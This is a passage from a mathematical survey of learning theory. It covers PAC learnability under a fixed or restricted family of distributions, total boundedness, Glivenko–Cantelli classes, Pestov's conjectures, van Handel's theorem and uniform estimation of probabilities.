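The learning rule fixes a cover with $N(\varepsilon/2)$ members before any data are drawn. Given the labelled sample, it returns the member of the cover that makes the fewest mistakes. It cannot return any other concept in the class, so the returned concept often disagrees with some of the labels.

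Some member $G$ of the cover has error at most $\varepsilon/2$, so on average it makes at most $\varepsilon n/2$ mistakes on $n$ examples. A member with error above $\varepsilon$ makes more than $\varepsilon n$ on average. Put a threshold halfway, at $3\varepsilon n/4$. By Chernoff's bounds on the number of successes in independent trials, $G$ reaches the threshold with probability at most $e^{-\varepsilon n/24}$, and a given bad member stays at or below it with probability at most $e^{-\varepsilon n/32}$. There are at most $N(\varepsilon/2)-1$ bad members, so the rule returns one of them with probability at most $N(\varepsilon/2)\,e^{-\varepsilon n/32}$. This is at most $\delta$ once

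$$n\ge\frac{32}{\varepsilon}\ln\frac{N(\varepsilon/2)}{\delta},$$

which is the sample size that Kulkarni gives when restating the theorem.

PAC learnability requires a single rule for all accuracies, so the rule must use finer covers as the sample grows. Given $n$ examples, it can use the smallest accuracy $\varepsilon$ among $1,1/2,1/4,\dots,2^{-n}$ for which the inequality holds with $\delta=\varepsilon$. Since every cover is finite, each accuracy $2^{-k}$ satisfies this condition once $n$ is large enough.

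For half-lines under the uniform distribution on $[0,1]$, the twenty half-lines with endpoints $0.025,0.075,\dots,0.975$ form a cover at distance 0.025. The formula then requires 3,835 examples for error 0.05 with 95% confidence. The rule that returns the half-line ending at the largest positive example needed only 59.

### Why an infinite packing defeats every rule

For the converse, take $k$ concepts that are pairwise more than $2\varepsilon$ apart, and fix a sample of $n$ points. As in the proof of Haussler's bound, the rule's output for each labelling is within $\varepsilon$ of at most one concept, so on this sample the rule succeeds for at most $2^n$ of the $k$ concepts.

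Now average over samples. A rule that achieves error $\varepsilon$ with confidence $1-\delta$ for every target succeeds, on average, for at least $(1-\delta)k$ of the concepts. Therefore

$$n\ge\log_2\big((1-\delta)k\big).$$

If the class is not totally bounded, then for some $\varepsilon$ no finite collection of concepts comes within $2\varepsilon$ of all the others. We can therefore keep adding concepts more than $2\varepsilon$ from all those already chosen, so $k$ can be arbitrarily large and no sample size is enough, which proves the theorem. The argument holds even if the rule uses full knowledge of $\mu$ and returns sets outside the class.

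Both bounds grow with the logarithm of the number of distinguishable concepts, but they differ by a factor of order $1/\varepsilon$. Either can be close to the number of examples actually needed. For example, let $A_j$ be the set of numbers in $[0,1]$ whose $j$-th binary digit is 1. Under the uniform distribution the digits are independent fair coin flips, so any two of these sets disagree with probability one half. Suppose the target is one of the first million sets. Each wrong set fits $n$ examples with probability $2^{-n}$, so 25 examples are enough to identify the target with 95% confidence. This is close to the lower bound of 20 because each example provides nearly a full bit of information.

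The distribution that gave the lower bound for distribution-free learning, with one common point and $d-1$ rare ones, is at the other extreme. A cover for this distribution needs at most $2^d$ sets, yet with suitable probabilities every rule needs more than $(d-1)/(32\varepsilon)$ examples, because most examples land on the common point and carry no information about the rare ones.

### What knowledge of the distribution is worth

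That lower bound applies even to a learner who knows the distribution, because the rule in the averaging argument is chosen after $\mu$ is fixed. Knowing the distribution therefore cannot change the order of the worst-case sample size by much for a class of finite VC dimension. *Proper Learnability and the Role of Unlabeled Data* (2025) puts the largest possible worst-case saving at a logarithmic factor.

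A class of infinite VC dimension may still be totally bounded under a particular distribution, so knowing the distribution can reduce the required sample size without limit. But even for a totally bounded class, the covering number $N(\varepsilon)$ can grow arbitrarily fast as $\varepsilon$ shrinks, so a class that is learnable under one distribution can still need arbitrarily large samples.

The cover also handles targets outside the class and noisy labels. Some member of the cover has error within $\varepsilon/2$ of the lowest error in the class. If the sample error rate of every member is within $\varepsilon/4$ of its true error, the member with the fewest mistakes is within $\varepsilon$ of the lowest error. By Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound,

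$$n\ge\frac{8}{\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac{2N(\varepsilon/2)}{\delta}$$

examples are enough. Total boundedness is thus the right condition for agnostic learning too. Hopkins, Kane and colleagues (2023), in *Do PAC-Learners Learn the Marginal Distribution?*, describe learning with and without a target in the class as statistically equivalent in more general settings as well. Benedek and Itai had already treated the case where each label is independently correct with some probability above one half.

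### Glivenko–Cantelli classes are totally bounded

If a class is Glivenko–Cantelli for $\mu$, every consistent rule learns it, so it is PAC learnable and hence totally bounded. We can also prove total boundedness without using learning, by considering the symmetric differences $C\,\triangle\,D$ of sets in the class. The labellings of a sample by $C$ and $D$ determine its labelling by $C\,\triangle\,D$, so if the original class produces $L_n$ labellings of a sample of $n$ points, the class of differences produces at most $L_n^2$. Its entropy per point is at most twice that of the original class and therefore tends to zero, so under the usual measurability conditions the differences also form a Glivenko–Cantelli class.

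For any $\varepsilon > 0$, there is a sample of $n$ points on which the frequency of every difference between two concepts is within $\varepsilon/2$ of its probability. Two concepts at distance $\varepsilon$ or more then disagree on at least one sample point, so they label the sample differently. Since $n$ points have only $2^n$ labelings, at most $2^n$ concepts can be pairwise at distance $\varepsilon$ or more, and a largest such collection is a finite $\varepsilon$-cover.

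Controlling the frequencies of the concepts themselves on that sample is not enough. Pestov's 2010 note reaches a correct conclusion, but its shorter proof misses this point. Pestov takes two concepts that are far apart but nearly agree on the sample, and infers that at least one of them has a frequency far from its probability. The digit sets $A_j$ show that this inference fails. In binary, $1/3=0.010101\dots$ and $2/3=0.101010\dots$, so every digit set contains exactly one point of the sample $\{1/3,2/3\}$. Each set's frequency therefore equals its probability, yet the sets for any two odd digits agree on both points while being one half apart.

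### Learnable by every consistent rule, but not Glivenko–Cantelli

Under a fixed distribution $\mu$, the Glivenko–Cantelli property implies consistent learnability, which implies PAC learnability. Neither converse holds in general. In the distribution-free theorem, we proved that PAC learnability implies uniform convergence by placing all the probability on a shattered set, which we cannot do when $\mu$ is fixed.

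The finite subsets of $[0,1]$ under the uniform distribution are consistently learnable but not Glivenko–Cantelli. They shatter every set of $2n$ distinct points, so the averaging argument can still assign random labels to points that the learner has not seen. But wrong labels at these points add nothing to the learner's error, because each counts in proportion to the probability of its point, and every point here has probability zero.

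All finite sets are at distance zero from the empty set, so under this distance the class amounts to a single concept. PAC learnability depends only on distances, so changing concepts on sets of probability zero cannot affect it. Such changes can affect uniform convergence, which depends on the sets themselves. For example, the class containing only the empty set is Glivenko–Cantelli, but the class of all finite sets is not. *Some contributions to fixed-distribution learning theory* (2000) makes the same point with an example in which uniform convergence depends on the choice of representative from each group of equivalent sets.

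### Learnable, but not by every consistent rule

If we also add the cofinite sets, those whose complement is finite, the class has only two concepts up to probability zero, $\varnothing$ and $[0,1]$, and these form a cover at every distance. Pestov (2011) observes in *PAC learnability under non-atomic measures* that a learner only has to choose between them. The first label determines the correct choice with probability one.

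Consistent rules can still fail. As when we added only the full interval to the finite sets, the rule that returns the set of points labelled 1 has error 1 if the target is $[0,1]$. Another consistent rule, which returns the complement of the points labelled 0 whenever the first label is 1, has error 0. We can no longer infer a small true error from the absence of mistakes on the sample, because that inference relied on uniform convergence over the error sets. When the target is $[0,1]$ and the rule returns a finite set $H$ containing the sample, the error set $[0,1]\setminus H$ has sample frequency 0 and probability 1.

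This failure does not require sets of probability zero. Consider again the countable class that contains, for each $n$, all unions of fewer than $\sqrt n$ of the intervals $[i/n,(i+1)/n]$. Every nonempty member has positive probability under the uniform distribution. The members built from intervals of length $1/n$ have total length below $1/\sqrt n$, so for any $\varepsilon>0$, all but finitely many members of the class are within $\varepsilon$ of the empty set. The class is therefore totally bounded and PAC learnable. But if the target is $[0,1/2]$, a consistent rule can cover the positive examples with extremely short intervals that avoid the negative ones, returning a set of nearly zero length whose error is close to one half.

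The same class is not learnable under some other non-atomic distributions. Take a random number whose base-5 digits are each 0 or 4, decided by fair coin flips. Its first $m$ digits place it in one of $2^m$ intervals of length $5^{-m}$. Since $2^m<\sqrt{5^m}$, the class contains every union of these intervals, including the event that the $m$-th digit is 4. These events are pairwise one half apart, so the class has no finite cover at small distances. The class is learnable under the middle-thirds Cantor distribution, where the base-3 digits are each 0 or 2, contrary to the claim in Pestov's 2010 note. That distribution needs $2^m$ intervals of length $3^{-m}$, more than the $\sqrt{3^m}$ that the class allows, and the probability of a union of fewer than $\sqrt n$ intervals again tends to zero as $n$ grows.

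### Known probabilities and no way to learn

Without the restriction to the first million digits, the sets $A_1,A_2,\dots$ are not PAC learnable under the uniform distribution, because there are infinitely many of them and any two differ on a set of probability one half. Any wrong answer from the class therefore has error exactly one half. The learner knows this in advance, and also knows that each set has probability exactly one half.

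The learning rule fails here at its first step, the choice of a finite cover. For any number of examples, infinitely many digit sets agree with the target on all of them, with probability one. By the packing argument, if the learner has 20 examples and the target is chosen at random from the first billion digit sets, any rule identifies the target with probability at most $2^{20}/10^9$, about one in a thousand. This probability falls towards zero as the number of candidates grows.

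For each fixed target, though, returning the first digit set that fits the sample eventually succeeds. If the target is $A_j$, this rule can err only by returning one of the $j-1$ earlier sets, so about $\log_2(j/\delta)$ examples are enough. This sample size grows without limit as $j$ increases, while PAC learnability requires one sample size for all targets.

If a class is not learnable under the uniform distribution, neither is any larger class that contains it. The one-parameter class of sets where $\sin(2\pi tx)>0$ includes, at $t=1,2,4,\dots$, the complements of the digit sets, up to finitely many points. It is therefore not learnable under the uniform distribution, and neither is the class of all measurable subsets of $[0,1]$.

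### Pestov's conjecture about consistent rules

Consistent learnability has no established criterion comparable to total boundedness or to Talagrand's theorem. In 2019 Pestov conjectured that a class is consistently learnable under $\mu$ exactly when any two of its members agree on every witness, except on a set of probability zero. The class can fit any labels inside a witness, and the idea is that this does no harm if the choice of labels never changes the error.

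The conjecture gives the right answer for all the examples above:

| Class, under the uniform distribution on $[0,1]$ | Members agree on every witness | Consistently learnable | PAC learnable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-lines (no witness) | yes | yes | yes |
| Finite subsets | yes | yes | yes |
| Finite and cofinite subsets | no | no | yes |
| Unions of fewer than $\sqrt n$ intervals of length $1/n$ | no | no | yes |
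| Binary-digit sets | no | no | no |

In the last four rows the whole interval is a witness. (The digit sets behave like the coin-flip events in the discussion of entropy, which shatter almost every sample.)

Published work, including the AI-assisted results of 2026, seems to contain no proof or refutation of the conjecture. But one direction has a short proof using Talagrand's theorem, and a small example refutes the other.

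Suppose members agree on every witness. Choose countably many witnesses whose union $W$ has the largest possible probability. Any two members agree on $W$ up to probability zero, because a countable union of sets of probability zero has probability zero. No witness of positive probability remains outside $W$, since adding it to the union would increase the union's probability. Talagrand's theorem, under its measurability condition, then implies that the class is Glivenko–Cantelli for the distribution restricted to the complement of $W$. A consistent rule's answer fits all the sample points there, so its error outside $W$ is small, and its error inside $W$ is zero. The class is therefore consistently learnable, as conjectured.

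For the other direction, let the class consist of all finite subsets of $[0,1/2)$ and the interval $[0,1]$. The set $[0,1/2)$ is a witness because the finite sets shatter every sample of distinct points in it. The empty set and $[0,1]$ disagree at every point of $[0,1/2)$, so under the conjecture the class would not be consistently learnable.

The class is learnable, however. Once an example falls in $[1/2,1]$, every consistent rule has error zero. If that example's label is 1, the only concept that fits is $[0,1]$. If the label is 0, the target and every concept that fits are finite sets. The probability that none of $n$ examples falls in $[1/2,1]$ is $2^{-n}$, whatever the target.

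The conjecture concerns only labels inside the witness, but a consistent rule must also fit the labels outside it, which can rule out the misleading concepts. A correct criterion would have to account for both. In a 2010 note, Pestov also asked for a criterion for PAC learnability in terms of shattering, which total boundedness does not provide.

### Targets outside the class

Uniform convergence guarantees that empirical risk minimisation comes close to the lowest error in the class, even when the target is outside the class. Pestov asked whether consistent learnability under $\mu$ is enough for this guarantee.

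The class that refutes the conjecture also shows that the answer is no. Let the target be $[0,0.6)$, which is outside the class. The best concept is $[0,1]$, with error 0.4, while every finite set has error 0.6. Among 1,000 examples, about 100 fall in $[0.5,0.6)$ and about 400 in $[0.6,1]$. The concept $[0,1]$ misclassifies those 400, while the finite set containing all the examples below 0.5 misclassifies only those 100. Empirical risk minimisation therefore returns a finite set, and its error stays at 0.6 however large the sample is.

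Even Pestov's stronger condition does not prevent this. If $[1/2,1]$ replaces $[0,1]$ in the class, all members agree on the left half up to probability zero. For the target $[0,0.9)$, the set $[1/2,1]$ has error 0.6 and mislabels about 60% of the sample. A finite set can reduce the sample error to about 40%, but its true error is 0.9.

Uniform convergence is not necessary for the guarantee either. If the class contains only the finite subsets of $[0,1]$, all its members have the same error on any given target, so whichever one empirical risk minimisation returns is optimal within the class. The guarantee for arbitrary targets therefore lies strictly between the Glivenko–Cantelli property and consistent learnability. *Some contributions to fixed-distribution learning theory* shows that a related notion, minimal empirical risk learnability, follows from uniform convergence and is equivalent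 to a condition called the shrinking width property.

For the target $[0,0.6)$, the rule of Benedek and Itai chooses between only $\varnothing$ and $[0,1]$, which cover the first of these two classes. These sets misclassify about 600 and 400 of the same 1,000 examples, respectively, so the rule returns $[0,1]$, the best concept in the class.

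## Restricted families of distributions and other estimators

A class can be learnable under one known distribution without being Glivenko–Cantelli for it. The two properties coincide when one sample size has to work for all distributions. Intermediate conditions include convergence under every distribution at a rate that may depend on the distribution, and convergence with a common sample size over a smaller family, such as all non-atomic distributions. We can also ask whether a learner who knows the family can estimate probabilities better than by counting frequencies.

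### Universal classes

All subsets of the natural numbers, like the finite ones alone, form a universal but not a uniform Glivenko–Cantelli class.

Atoms never prevent convergence, so a class is universal exactly when it is Glivenko–Cantelli for every non-atomic distribution. Dudley and colleagues note this and give a simple way to build universal classes. Under the usual measurability conditions, a class is universal if the domain can be split into countably many measurable pieces and the class has finite VC dimension on each, even if these dimensions are unbounded. The argument is the same as for the subsets of $\mathbb N$, where the pieces are single numbers. For any distribution, finitely many pieces carry all but $\varepsilon$ of the probability.

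Some universal classes have no such cut. In an example from the same paper, a finite subset of $[0,1]$ with $m$ points belongs to the class if it lies in an interval of length at most $1/m$. Given a non-atomic distribution and $\varepsilon>0$, choose $m$ large enough that every interval of length $1/m$ has probability below $\varepsilon$. The sets in the class with fewer than $m$ points have VC dimension $m-1$, so their frequencies converge uniformly to zero. Every other set in the class lies in an interval of length at most $1/m$. Intervals have VC dimension 2, so the frequencies of these short intervals, and therefore of the sets inside them, eventually stay below $2\varepsilon$. The class is therefore universal. But if we cut $[0,1]$ into countably many pieces, at least one piece has positive length. For every $k$, that piece contains $k$ points within an interval of length $1/k$, and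 the class shatters them, so its VC dimension on that piece is infinite.

Dudley and colleagues also looked for a criterion based on infinite sets for which the class shatters every finite subset. If such a set is Borel and uncountable, some non-atomic distribution is concentrated on it, and the class is not Glivenko–Cantelli for that distribution. If no such set exists, a suitably measurable class is universal. If the class were not universal, Talagrand's theorem would provide a witness of irregularity, and an infinite sequence of independent draws from the witness would almost surely form such a set. Neither condition settles the case where such sets exist but are all countable, as with the class of all subsets of $\mathbb N$.

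### Total boundedness under every distribution

A theorem of van Handel gives a complete answer for separable classes. A class is separable if it has a countable subclass such that, for every concept $C$ in the class and every finite set of points, some member of the subclass labels those points exactly as $C$ does. The class of closed intervals is separable because the intervals with rational endpoints form such a subclass.

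The theorem uses two further notions. An $\varepsilon$-bracket for $\mu$ is a pair of measurable sets $L\subseteq U$ with $\mu(U\setminus L)\le\varepsilon$, and it covers every concept $C$ with $L\subseteq C\subseteq U$. A sequence of sets $A_1,A_2,\dots$ is $\sigma$-independent if, for every infinite sequence of yes-or-no choices, some point lies in every $A_n$ marked yes and in no other. For example, the sets $A_n$ of numbers whose $2n$-th binary digit is 1 are $\sigma$-independent, because we can set the even-numbered digits to match any choices and alternate the odd-numbered ones between 0 and 1 so that the number has only one binary expansion.

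For a separable class on a standard Borel space, the following are equivalent:

- The class is universally Glivenko–Cantelli.
- For every distribution and every $\varepsilon>0$, finitely many $\varepsilon$-brackets cover the class.
- The class is totally bounded under every distribution.
- The class contains no $\sigma$-independent sequence.

Brackets extend the grid argument for half-lines. If $L\subseteq C\subseteq U$, then

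$$\mu_n(L)-\mu(L)-\varepsilon\le\mu_n(C)-\mu(C)\le\mu_n(U)-\mu(U)+\varepsilon.$$

If there are finitely many brackets, the law of large numbers makes the outer gaps small for all of them at once, so the frequencies of all concepts converge uniformly. The brackets also give a finite cover, because every concept in a bracket is within $\varepsilon$ of that bracket's $L$.

Suppose the class contains a $\sigma$-independent sequence of sets $A_j$. We flip a fair coin for each $j$ and pick a point that lies in exactly those $A_j$ whose coins came up heads. In a standard Borel space we can make this choice measurably, and the random point has a distribution under which the sets $A_j$ are independent events of probability one half. They behave like the binary-digit sets under the uniform distribution, so the class is neither totally bounded nor Glivenko–Cantelli for this distribution.

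The hardest step is to find a $\sigma$-independent sequence when, for some $\mu$ and $\varepsilon$, no finite number of brackets covers the class. Any partition of the domain into finitely many pieces gives each concept a bracket $[L, U]$, where $L$ is the union of the pieces inside the concept and $U$ is the union of the pieces it meets. There are only finitely many such brackets, so for every partition, some concept must split pieces of total probability above $\varepsilon$. Separability lets us ignore sets of probability zero here. A compactness argument then gives a region $A$ of positive probability such that, for any finite list of subsets of $A$ with positive probability, some concept divides every set on the list into two parts of positive probability.

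We choose $C_1$ to split $A$, then $C_2$ to split both parts, then $C_3$ to split all four, and so on. After $n$ steps all $2^n$ combinations occur. Before each new split, we shrink each part to a compact subset of positive probability. Nested nonempty compact sets have a common point, so every infinite combination also contains a point, and the sequence $C_1,C_2,\dots$ is $\sigma$-independent.

Finite combinations alone would not be enough. Let the domain be the set of all sequences of zeros and ones that are eventually zero, and let $A_j$ be the set of sequences whose $j$-th entry is 1. Every finite combination of these sets occurs, but no point lies in every $A_j$. The domain is countable, so the class of sets $A_j$ is universal.

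### When learnability and uniform convergence coincide

By the Benedek–Itai theorem, a class is PAC learnable under $\mu$ if and only if it is totally bounded under $\mu$. A separable class is therefore PAC learnable under each distribution exactly when it is universally Glivenko–Cantelli.

The rule in the Benedek–Itai theorem uses a cover built for one known distribution. If such a rule exists for every distribution and the class is separable, van Handel's theorem implies that every consistent rule learns the class under every distribution, and only the sample size depends on $\mu$.

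The theorem requires the class to be separable. Without this assumption, the class of finite subsets of $[0,1]$ would be a counterexample. It is totally bounded under every distribution, since finitely many atoms carry almost all of the atomic part and finite sets have probability zero under the rest, but it is not Glivenko–Cantelli for any non-atomic distribution. The class is not separable because the members of any countable subclass contain only countably many points between them. Some $x$ therefore lies in none of these members, so none of them labels $x$ as the concept $\{x\}$ does.

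The equivalence between learnability and the Glivenko–Cantelli property can fail when both are required for only one distribution, even if the class is countable. For example, the class of unions of fewer than $\sqrt n$ intervals of length $1/n$, where $n$ ranges over the positive integers, is learnable under the uniform distribution but is not Glivenko–Cantelli for it. This does not contradict the theorem, because the class is not learnable under the distribution of a number whose base-5 digits are chosen at random from 0 and 4.

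The bracket argument uses independence only to show that the frequencies of finitely many sets converge. Van Handel concludes that, for separable universal classes, frequencies also converge uniformly when the data come from a stationary ergodic sequence, whose observations may be dependent. If the sequence is stationary but not ergodic, the frequencies converge uniformly to random limits.

However, counting brackets does not give a convergence rate that holds for all distributions. Van Handel constructs a countable class of subsets of $\mathbb N$ with VC dimension 2 for which, with a suitable choice of distribution, the number of brackets grows as fast as we like as $\varepsilon$ shrinks. The same sample size suffices for every distribution on this class, but we cannot prove this by counting brackets.

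### A common sample size for all non-atomic distributions

In 1997 Mathukumalli Vidyasagar asked which classes are PAC learnable under all non-atomic distributions, with the same learning rule and sample size for every distribution. Finite VC dimension is enough but not necessary, since the class of finite and cofinite subsets of $[0,1]$ is learnable in this sense and has infinite VC dimension.

A non-atomic distribution gives probability zero to every countable set, so a suitable dimension should ignore countable sets. *PAC learnability of a concept class under non-atomic measures* (Pestov, 2010) replaces the points in the definition of shattering with uncountable sets. The VC dimension modulo countable sets is the largest $d$ for which there are uncountable sets $B_1,\dots,B_d$ such that, for every subcollection of them, some concept contains all the sets in the subcollection and is disjoint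 from the others. This dimension is 1 for the class of finite and cofinite subsets of $[0,1]$, because the concepts $\varnothing$ and $[0,1]$ shatter a single uncountable set, but no finite or cofinite set can contain one uncountable set and be disjoint from another.

Pestov proved that a class of Borel sets is PAC learnable under all non-atomic distributions exactly when this dimension is finite. The proof that finite dimension is sufficient assumes Martin's Axiom, which does not follow from the standard axioms of set theory and is weaker than the continuum hypothesis.

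To see that the dimension must be finite, suppose the class shatters $d$ uncountable sets, which we can take to be Borel. Each then supports a non-atomic distribution. Mix these distributions equally. The distance between concepts for different selections of the sets is the fraction of sets on which the selections disagree, so the learner faces the same task as with all subsets of $d$ equally likely points. Pestov shows that at least $e^{d/8}$ of these concepts are pairwise more than $1/4$ apart. By the packing bound, the learner therefore needs a sample that grows in proportion to $d$ to achieve error at most $1/8$, about 18 examples when $d=100$. If $d$ can be arbitrarily large, no sample size is enough.

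For the other direction, let the dimension be $d$ and consider first a countable subclass. Whenever it shatters $d+1$ points, it does so with $2^{d+1}$ concepts, one for each subset of the points. Each point lies in a cell, the set of all points that belong to exactly the same concepts among these $2^{d+1}$. The concepts shatter the $d+1$ cells too, so at least one cell is countable because the dimension is $d$. A countable subclass has only countably many choices of $2^{d+1}$ concepts, so deleting every countable cell that arises from any of these choices removes only a countable set. The subclass shatters no $d+1$ points outside that set. For non-atomic distributions, every countable subclass therefore behaves like a class of VC dimension at most $d$.

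The full class may still be too large for uniform convergence, so Pestov restricts which concepts the rule can return. The argument is simplest under the continuum hypothesis, which lets us arrange the concepts in a transfinite list where each has only countably many predecessors. The rule returns the first concept on the list that fits the sample. For a given target, it can therefore return only the target or one of its predecessors. These form a countable subclass, and uniform convergence over it makes the error small. The sample size depends on $d$ but not on the target or the distribution.

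For example, when the class consists of the finite and cofinite sets and the target is $[0,1]$, the finite sets before $[0,1]$ on the list contain only countably many points in total. A random point almost surely lies in none of them, so after one example the rule returns a cofinite set, which has error zero. The consistent rule that fails here returns the set of sample points, which can be any of uncountably many finite sets, depending on the sample.

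No extra axiom is necessary if every concept is the pointwise limit of a sequence from one countable subclass, a condition slightly stronger than van Handel's separability. Any labelling that a concept produces on finitely many points then also comes from the countable subclass, so the whole class has VC dimension at most $d$ outside one countable set. Learnability, consistent learnability and uniform convergence over all non-atomic distributions are then equivalent again.

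Requiring one sample size to work for all non-atomic distributions is still a strong condition. The class of all unions of the intervals $[k,k+1)$ with $k=0,1,2,\dots$ has VC dimension 1 on each interval, so it is universally Glivenko–Cantelli and every consistent rule learns it under each distribution. But it shatters the collection of these intervals, each of which is an uncountable set, so no sample size works for all non-atomic distributions.

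### Replacing frequencies with another estimator

So far we have estimated every probability by a sample frequency, which can be a poor choice when there is a single known distribution. For infinitely many independent events $A_1,A_2,\dots$ of probability one half, the largest gap between frequency and probability is one half at every sample size. A learner who knows the distribution can estimate each of these probabilities as one half, without any data, and make no error.

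For a single distribution this is always possible, so the question becomes interesting only when the learner knows a family of distributions and not which member produced the data. Devale and colleagues define the problem for a countable class $A_1,A_2,\dots$. Each data point supplies an infinite row of zeros and ones that records which sets contain it. The mean vector of a distribution lists the probabilities $q_j=\mu(A_j)$. An estimator turns $n$ rows into a vector of estimates $\tilde q_1,\tilde q_2,\dots$. A family of distributions is uniformly mean estimable if there is one estimator such that, for every distribution in the family,

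$$\mathbb E\sup_j|\tilde q_j-q_j|\to0.$$

"Uniformly" means uniformly over the sets, and the speed of convergence may depend on the distribution. If the estimator is the empirical frequency, the condition means that the class is Glivenko–Cantelli for each distribution in the family.

### Independent events: when frequencies work

Cohen and Kontorovich (2022), in *Local Glivenko-Cantelli*, found out exactly when frequencies succeed for product distributions, under which the events $A_j$ are independent. Replacing a set by its complement does not change the size of its gap, so we can assume that every $p_j=\mu(A_j)$ is at most one half. The probabilities must tend to zero, because infinitely many events with probabilities bounded away from zero fail like the fair coins. We can then number the sets so that the probabilities decrease. Frequencies converge uniformly exactly when

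$$T(p)=\sup_j\frac{\ln(j+1)}{\ln(1/p_j)}<\infty.$$

This means that the probabilities must fall at least as fast as some power of $1/j$, with $p_j\le(j+1)^{-c}$ for some $c>0$. Probabilities of $1/\sqrt{j+1}$ would qualify after the first few terms, but $1/\log_2(j+3)$ decreases too slowly.

The $j$th set contains all $n$ sample points with probability $p_j^n$. If $p_j$ falls more slowly than every negative power of $j$, the sum of $p_j^n$ over $j$ is infinite for every $n$. The events are independent, so by the second Borel–Cantelli lemma, infinitely many sets contain the entire sample with probability one. These sets have frequency 1, but their probabilities tend to zero, so the supremum of the gaps between frequency and probability is 1 at every sample size and uniform convergence fails.

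If $p_j\le(j+1)^{-c}$, a set has frequency at least $\varepsilon$ only if it contains some group of at least $\varepsilon n$ sample points. There are at most $2^n$ groups, so this has probability at most

$$2^np_j^{\varepsilon n}\le\big(2(j+1)^{-c\varepsilon}\big)^n.$$

For $j$ beyond some $J$, the expression in brackets is at most $(j+1)^{-c\varepsilon/2}$. The sum of its $n$-th powers over these $j$ tends to zero as $n$ grows, and the law of large numbers covers the finitely many other sets. This direction does not use independence, and Cohen and Kontorovich state it for arbitrary distributions.

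The rate depends on a second quantity, $S(p)=\sup_jp_j\ln(j+1)$. For product distributions with finite $T(p)$, the expected largest gap is eventually of order $\sqrt{S(p)/n}$. For finite samples Cohen and Kontorovich proved an upper bound of order

$$\sqrt{\frac{S(p)}n}+\frac{T(p)\ln n}n$$

and conjectured that the factor $\ln n$ was unnecessary. Blanchard and Voráček (2023), in *Tight Bounds for Local Glivenko-Cantelli*, determined the behaviour at every sample size up to constants, and their bounds refute the conjecture. Suppose there are $n$ independent events, each of probability $1/n$. On average each contains one of the $n$ sample points, but the fullest contains about $\ln n/\ln\ln n$. That is more than the conjectured bound allows when $n$ is large.

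### What a better estimator needs to know

Empirical frequencies do not converge uniformly when $p_j=1/\log_2(j+3)$, but a learner who knows that the probabilities tend to zero in the given order can estimate them uniformly. Given $n$ observations, the learner uses the frequencies of the first $n$ sets and estimates zero for all later ones. By Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound, the errors on the first $n$ sets are, with high probability, at most of order $\sqrt{\ln n/n}$. The errors on later sets are at most the largest remaining probability, which tends to zero.

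This estimator relies on knowing that each late set is rare. *The Empirical Mean is Minimax Optimal for Local Glivenko-Cantelli* (Cohen, Kontorovich and Weiss, 2024) studies families of product distributions where this is unknown. In these families each $q_j$ tends towards 0 or 1, and the family is closed under replacing any selection of the $q_j$ with $1-q_j$. If any estimator succeeds for such a family, then $T$ is finite for every member and frequencies succeed too. The learner has to decide for every set whether it or its complement is rare. The decision is wrong if all $n$ sample points fall on the rare side, and when $T$ is infinite this almost surely happens for some set.

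Structure in the probabilities can restore the advantage. If all the $q_j$ equal the same unknown number $c$ and the events are independent, then by the law of large numbers the infinitely many entries in a single row average to $c$. Cohen and colleagues show that a learner can test for this pattern and use frequencies if it is absent. They conjectured that the same is true for countable collections of sufficiently different patterns.

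### Choosing from a list of mean vectors

Devale and colleagues proved a more general result. They start with a countable family, whose mean vectors we can put in a list $q^1,q^2,\dots$. From $n$ data points, the estimator computes the frequencies of only the first $n$ sets. It then returns the first of the vectors $q^1,\dots,q^n$ that is within

$$\sqrt{\frac{3\ln n}n}$$

of all these frequencies. By Hoeffding's inequality, one frequency misses its probability by more than this with chance at most $2/n^6$, so any of the $n$ does with chance at most $2/n^5$. For 10,000 data points the tolerance is about 0.053.

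The true vector therefore almost always passes the test once $n$ is large enough to include it. Only finitely many vectors come before it on the list, and each differs from it at some set. These earlier vectors fail the test when $n is large enough to include all these sets and the tolerance is less than half of each difference. With probability one, the estimator eventually returns the exact mean vector. The infinitely many misleading frequencies further along the row don't affect the result, because the estimator doesn't use them.

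The method extends to families with separable mean vectors. In such a family, for every $\varepsilon>0$, some countable list of vectors contains one within $\varepsilon$ of each mean vector at all sets simultaneously. The estimator searches this list with the tolerance increased by $\varepsilon$, repeats the search for $\varepsilon=1/2,1/4,1/8,\dots$, and returns a mean vector compatible with the results at as many successive scales as possible. For a fixed $c$, the product distributions with $|q_j-1/2|\le c/\sqrt j$ form a separable family. After finitely many sets, all the probabilities are within $\varepsilon$ of one half, so the list can consist of vectors with rational values for the earlier sets and one half for the rest.

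Devale and colleagues suggest using such estimators instead of empirical risk minimisation. For the binary-digit sets under the uniform distribution, each target gives one vector of errors. There are only countably many targets, so the estimator eventually recovers all the errors exactly, even though infinitely many wrong digit sets fit any sample.

### Estimation without separability

The set of possible mean vectors need not be separable. If every set has probability 0 or 1, one data point determines the entire mean vector. But there are uncountably many possible vectors, and any two differ by 1 at some set, so the set of vectors is not separable.

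Devale and colleagues give a less obvious example in which the sets are independent events indexed by the nodes of an infinite binary tree. The sets along one unknown infinite branch have probability $2/3$, and all others have probability $1/3$. Any two possible mean vectors differ by $1/3$ at some set, and there are uncountably many branches, so the set of mean vectors is not separable. The estimator averages the frequencies along each branch. On the true branch, the average tends to $2/3$. Every other branch leaves the true one after finitely many nodes, so its expected average tends to $1/3$.

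The estimator has to control all branches at once. Down to depth $d$ there are $2^d$ of them, and each average uses $dn$ independent entries. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that any average is off by more than $1/\sqrt n$ is at most

$$2^d\cdot2e^{-2d}.$$

These probabilities have a finite sum over $d$, so with 36 data points every false branch has a limiting average of at most $1/3+1/6=1/2$, and the estimator identifies the true branch with probability one.

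If each set can independently have probability $1/3$ or $2/3$, without the tree structure, no estimator works. At every sample size, infinitely many sets of probability $1/3$ contain all the data points and so look more like sets of probability $2/3$. But if we pair each $A_j$ with another set that has probability 1 when $\mu(A_j)=2/3$ and probability 0 otherwise, a single data point reveals every $\mu(A_j)$. Adding sets to a class can never reduce the largest gap between frequencies and probabilities, but here adding them makes estimation possible. A criterion for when estimation is possible therefore cannot simply forbid a bad pattern among some of the sets.

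### Countable unions and open questions

A countable union of estimable families is estimable. Suppose the $i$-th family has its own estimator, and the learner does not know which family contains the true distribution. Devale and colleagues split the data into two halves and use the first half to compute a candidate vector from each of the first $n$ estimators. If two candidates differ by more than $4\varepsilon$ at some set, the combined estimator compares their values there with the frequency of that set in the second half. A candidate passes only if it is close enough to the frequency in all its comparisons.

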